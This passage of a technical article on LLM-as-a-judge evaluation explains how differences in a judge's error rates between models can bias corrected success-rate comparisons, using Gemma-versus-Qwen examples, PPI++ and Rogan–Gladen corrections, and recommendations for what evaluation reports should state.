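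Using each model's own error rates avoided this false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead by about 10 points. With Mistral Large, its interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 points and missed the true difference. The calibration questions may have happened to favor Gemma. PPI++ relies heavily on the labeled sample when J is low, which would also explain why its estimates with the two judges were so similar.

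Some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable. Under the answer key, a correct letter counts even if the reasoning behind it is poor, but the judges had instructions to reject poor reasoning. If Gemma more often reached the right letter through incomplete reasoning, the judges' measured sensitivity would be lower for Gemma. The raw scores would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how often each model answered correctly.

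The models were nearly tied in mathematics, but both the raw scores and the shared correction gave Qwen a statistically significant lead with either judge. The model-specific PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the true difference, but their intervals extended roughly 7 points on either side.

Two further subjects show that an accurate raw comparison can be luck. In law, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, but their true rates were 33.4% and 30.8%. The raw difference of 2.5 points nearly matched the true difference of 2.6. But the judge's J was below 0.2 for both models, so if its error rates had been the same for both, the raw difference would have been only about half a point. In engineering, the true difference was 1.2 points, but the same judge's raw difference was 9.3, and shared calibration increased it to 20.8.

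### J and its difference between models as warning signs

The case study recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between them. When J is low, any corrected estimate deserves caution. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, using the same calibration for both models is hard to defend. Biology failed both checks, since J was below 0.2 for Gemma's answers and about 0.3 higher for Qwen's.

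The mathematics results passed the checks, but the corrected comparison was still misleading. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. But the interval for Mistral Large ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so the difference could have been large or zero. That is too much uncertainty for comparing nearly tied models.

The difference in J can also hide the errors that matter. The next table compares the judges' error rates on the mathematics answers. The bias for Gemma 4 31B is calculated from its error rates using the formula above.

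| Judge | Sensitivity, Gemma minus Qwen | Specificity, Gemma minus Qwen | Difference in J | Bias from sharing Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −6.0 points | −6.0 points | −0.12 | −5.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −4.1 points | +1.1 points | −0.03 | −4.9 points |

The difference in J is four times as large for Mistral Large as for Gemma 4, but the biases are almost the same. Mistral Large rejected more of Gemma's correct answers but also accepted more of its incorrect ones, and these errors partly canceled in Gemma's score. Gemma 4 rejected more of Gemma's correct and incorrect answers, and both changes lowered the score. In J, however, the higher specificity offset part of the lower sensitivity. An evaluator should therefore put the separate differences into the bias formula and calculate an interval for the result. If the interval is about as wide as the gap between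 the models, the shared calibration can't support a claim about which model is better.

Checking whether models can safely share estimates of the judge's error rates can take as many labels as sharing would save. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 680 correct answers from each model. If 74% of the answers are correct, this requires labeling about 920 per model. Those labels alone would measure each success rate to within about 3 percentage points. Sharing could still save labels in later evaluations of the same models, but a newly released model would need its own check.

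Using a shared correction for both models can also be worse than not correcting at all. In the paper's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had more bias than the raw comparison, and its interval contained the true difference less often.

A more direct check is to label both sides of the comparison on the same questions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) did this for a study of whether follow-up prompts lead models to make unsupported claims about nonexistent things, such as an invented film. The automatic scorer, which combined rules with an LLM judge, looked good overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 on 288 responses. But the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain much of that variation.

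Crayton then compared four prompts, two of them new, on the same 300 combinations of model and question, and had another LLM rate the responses. In the scorer's ratings, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. In the second LLM's ratings, the increase was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For a more forceful prompt, the increase was 11.3 points in the scorer's ratings and 7.0 in the second LLM's, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Correcting the scorer's ratings with error rates from the 48 responses per prompt gave 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. Rating the matched responses directly was therefore much more informative, though it took many more ratings and Crayton had no human labels to check them against.

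### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can judge a reported success rate only if they know how the evaluator produced it. The table shows what a report could state for the previous section's main example, in which people labeled 200 of a model's 1,200 answers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge and prompt | Exact model version and settings, full prompt, and whether the judge saw a reference answer |
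| Success rate | 62.1% raw, 72.1% after correction with PPI++ |
| Judge's error rates for this model | Sensitivity 85% (95% interval 78% to 90%), specificity 96% (88% to 99%) |
| Calibration design | 200 answers drawn at random from this model's answers, with no labels from other models |
| Uncertainty | ±4.5 points, covering the choice of questions and labeled answers but not repeated runs of the judge |

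The full prompt matters because a change in wording can turn a lenient judge into a strict one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* reports that, on answers where almost all the judge designs agreed, false acceptances made up 70% of the errors with the basic prompt and 13% with the longest one.

Giving both the raw and the corrected success rate lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction. Evaluators should report the judge's error rates separately for each model or prompt compared, since a pooled rate can hide differences that distort the comparison. If models share a calibration set, evaluators should state which model produced its answers and give evidence that the judge's error rates are similar for the other models.

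A comparison also needs its own interval, calculated from the paired results on the same questions. If J is low or the error rates clearly differ between models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result. In the biology comparison, that would have meant reporting that these judges couldn't establish which model was better.
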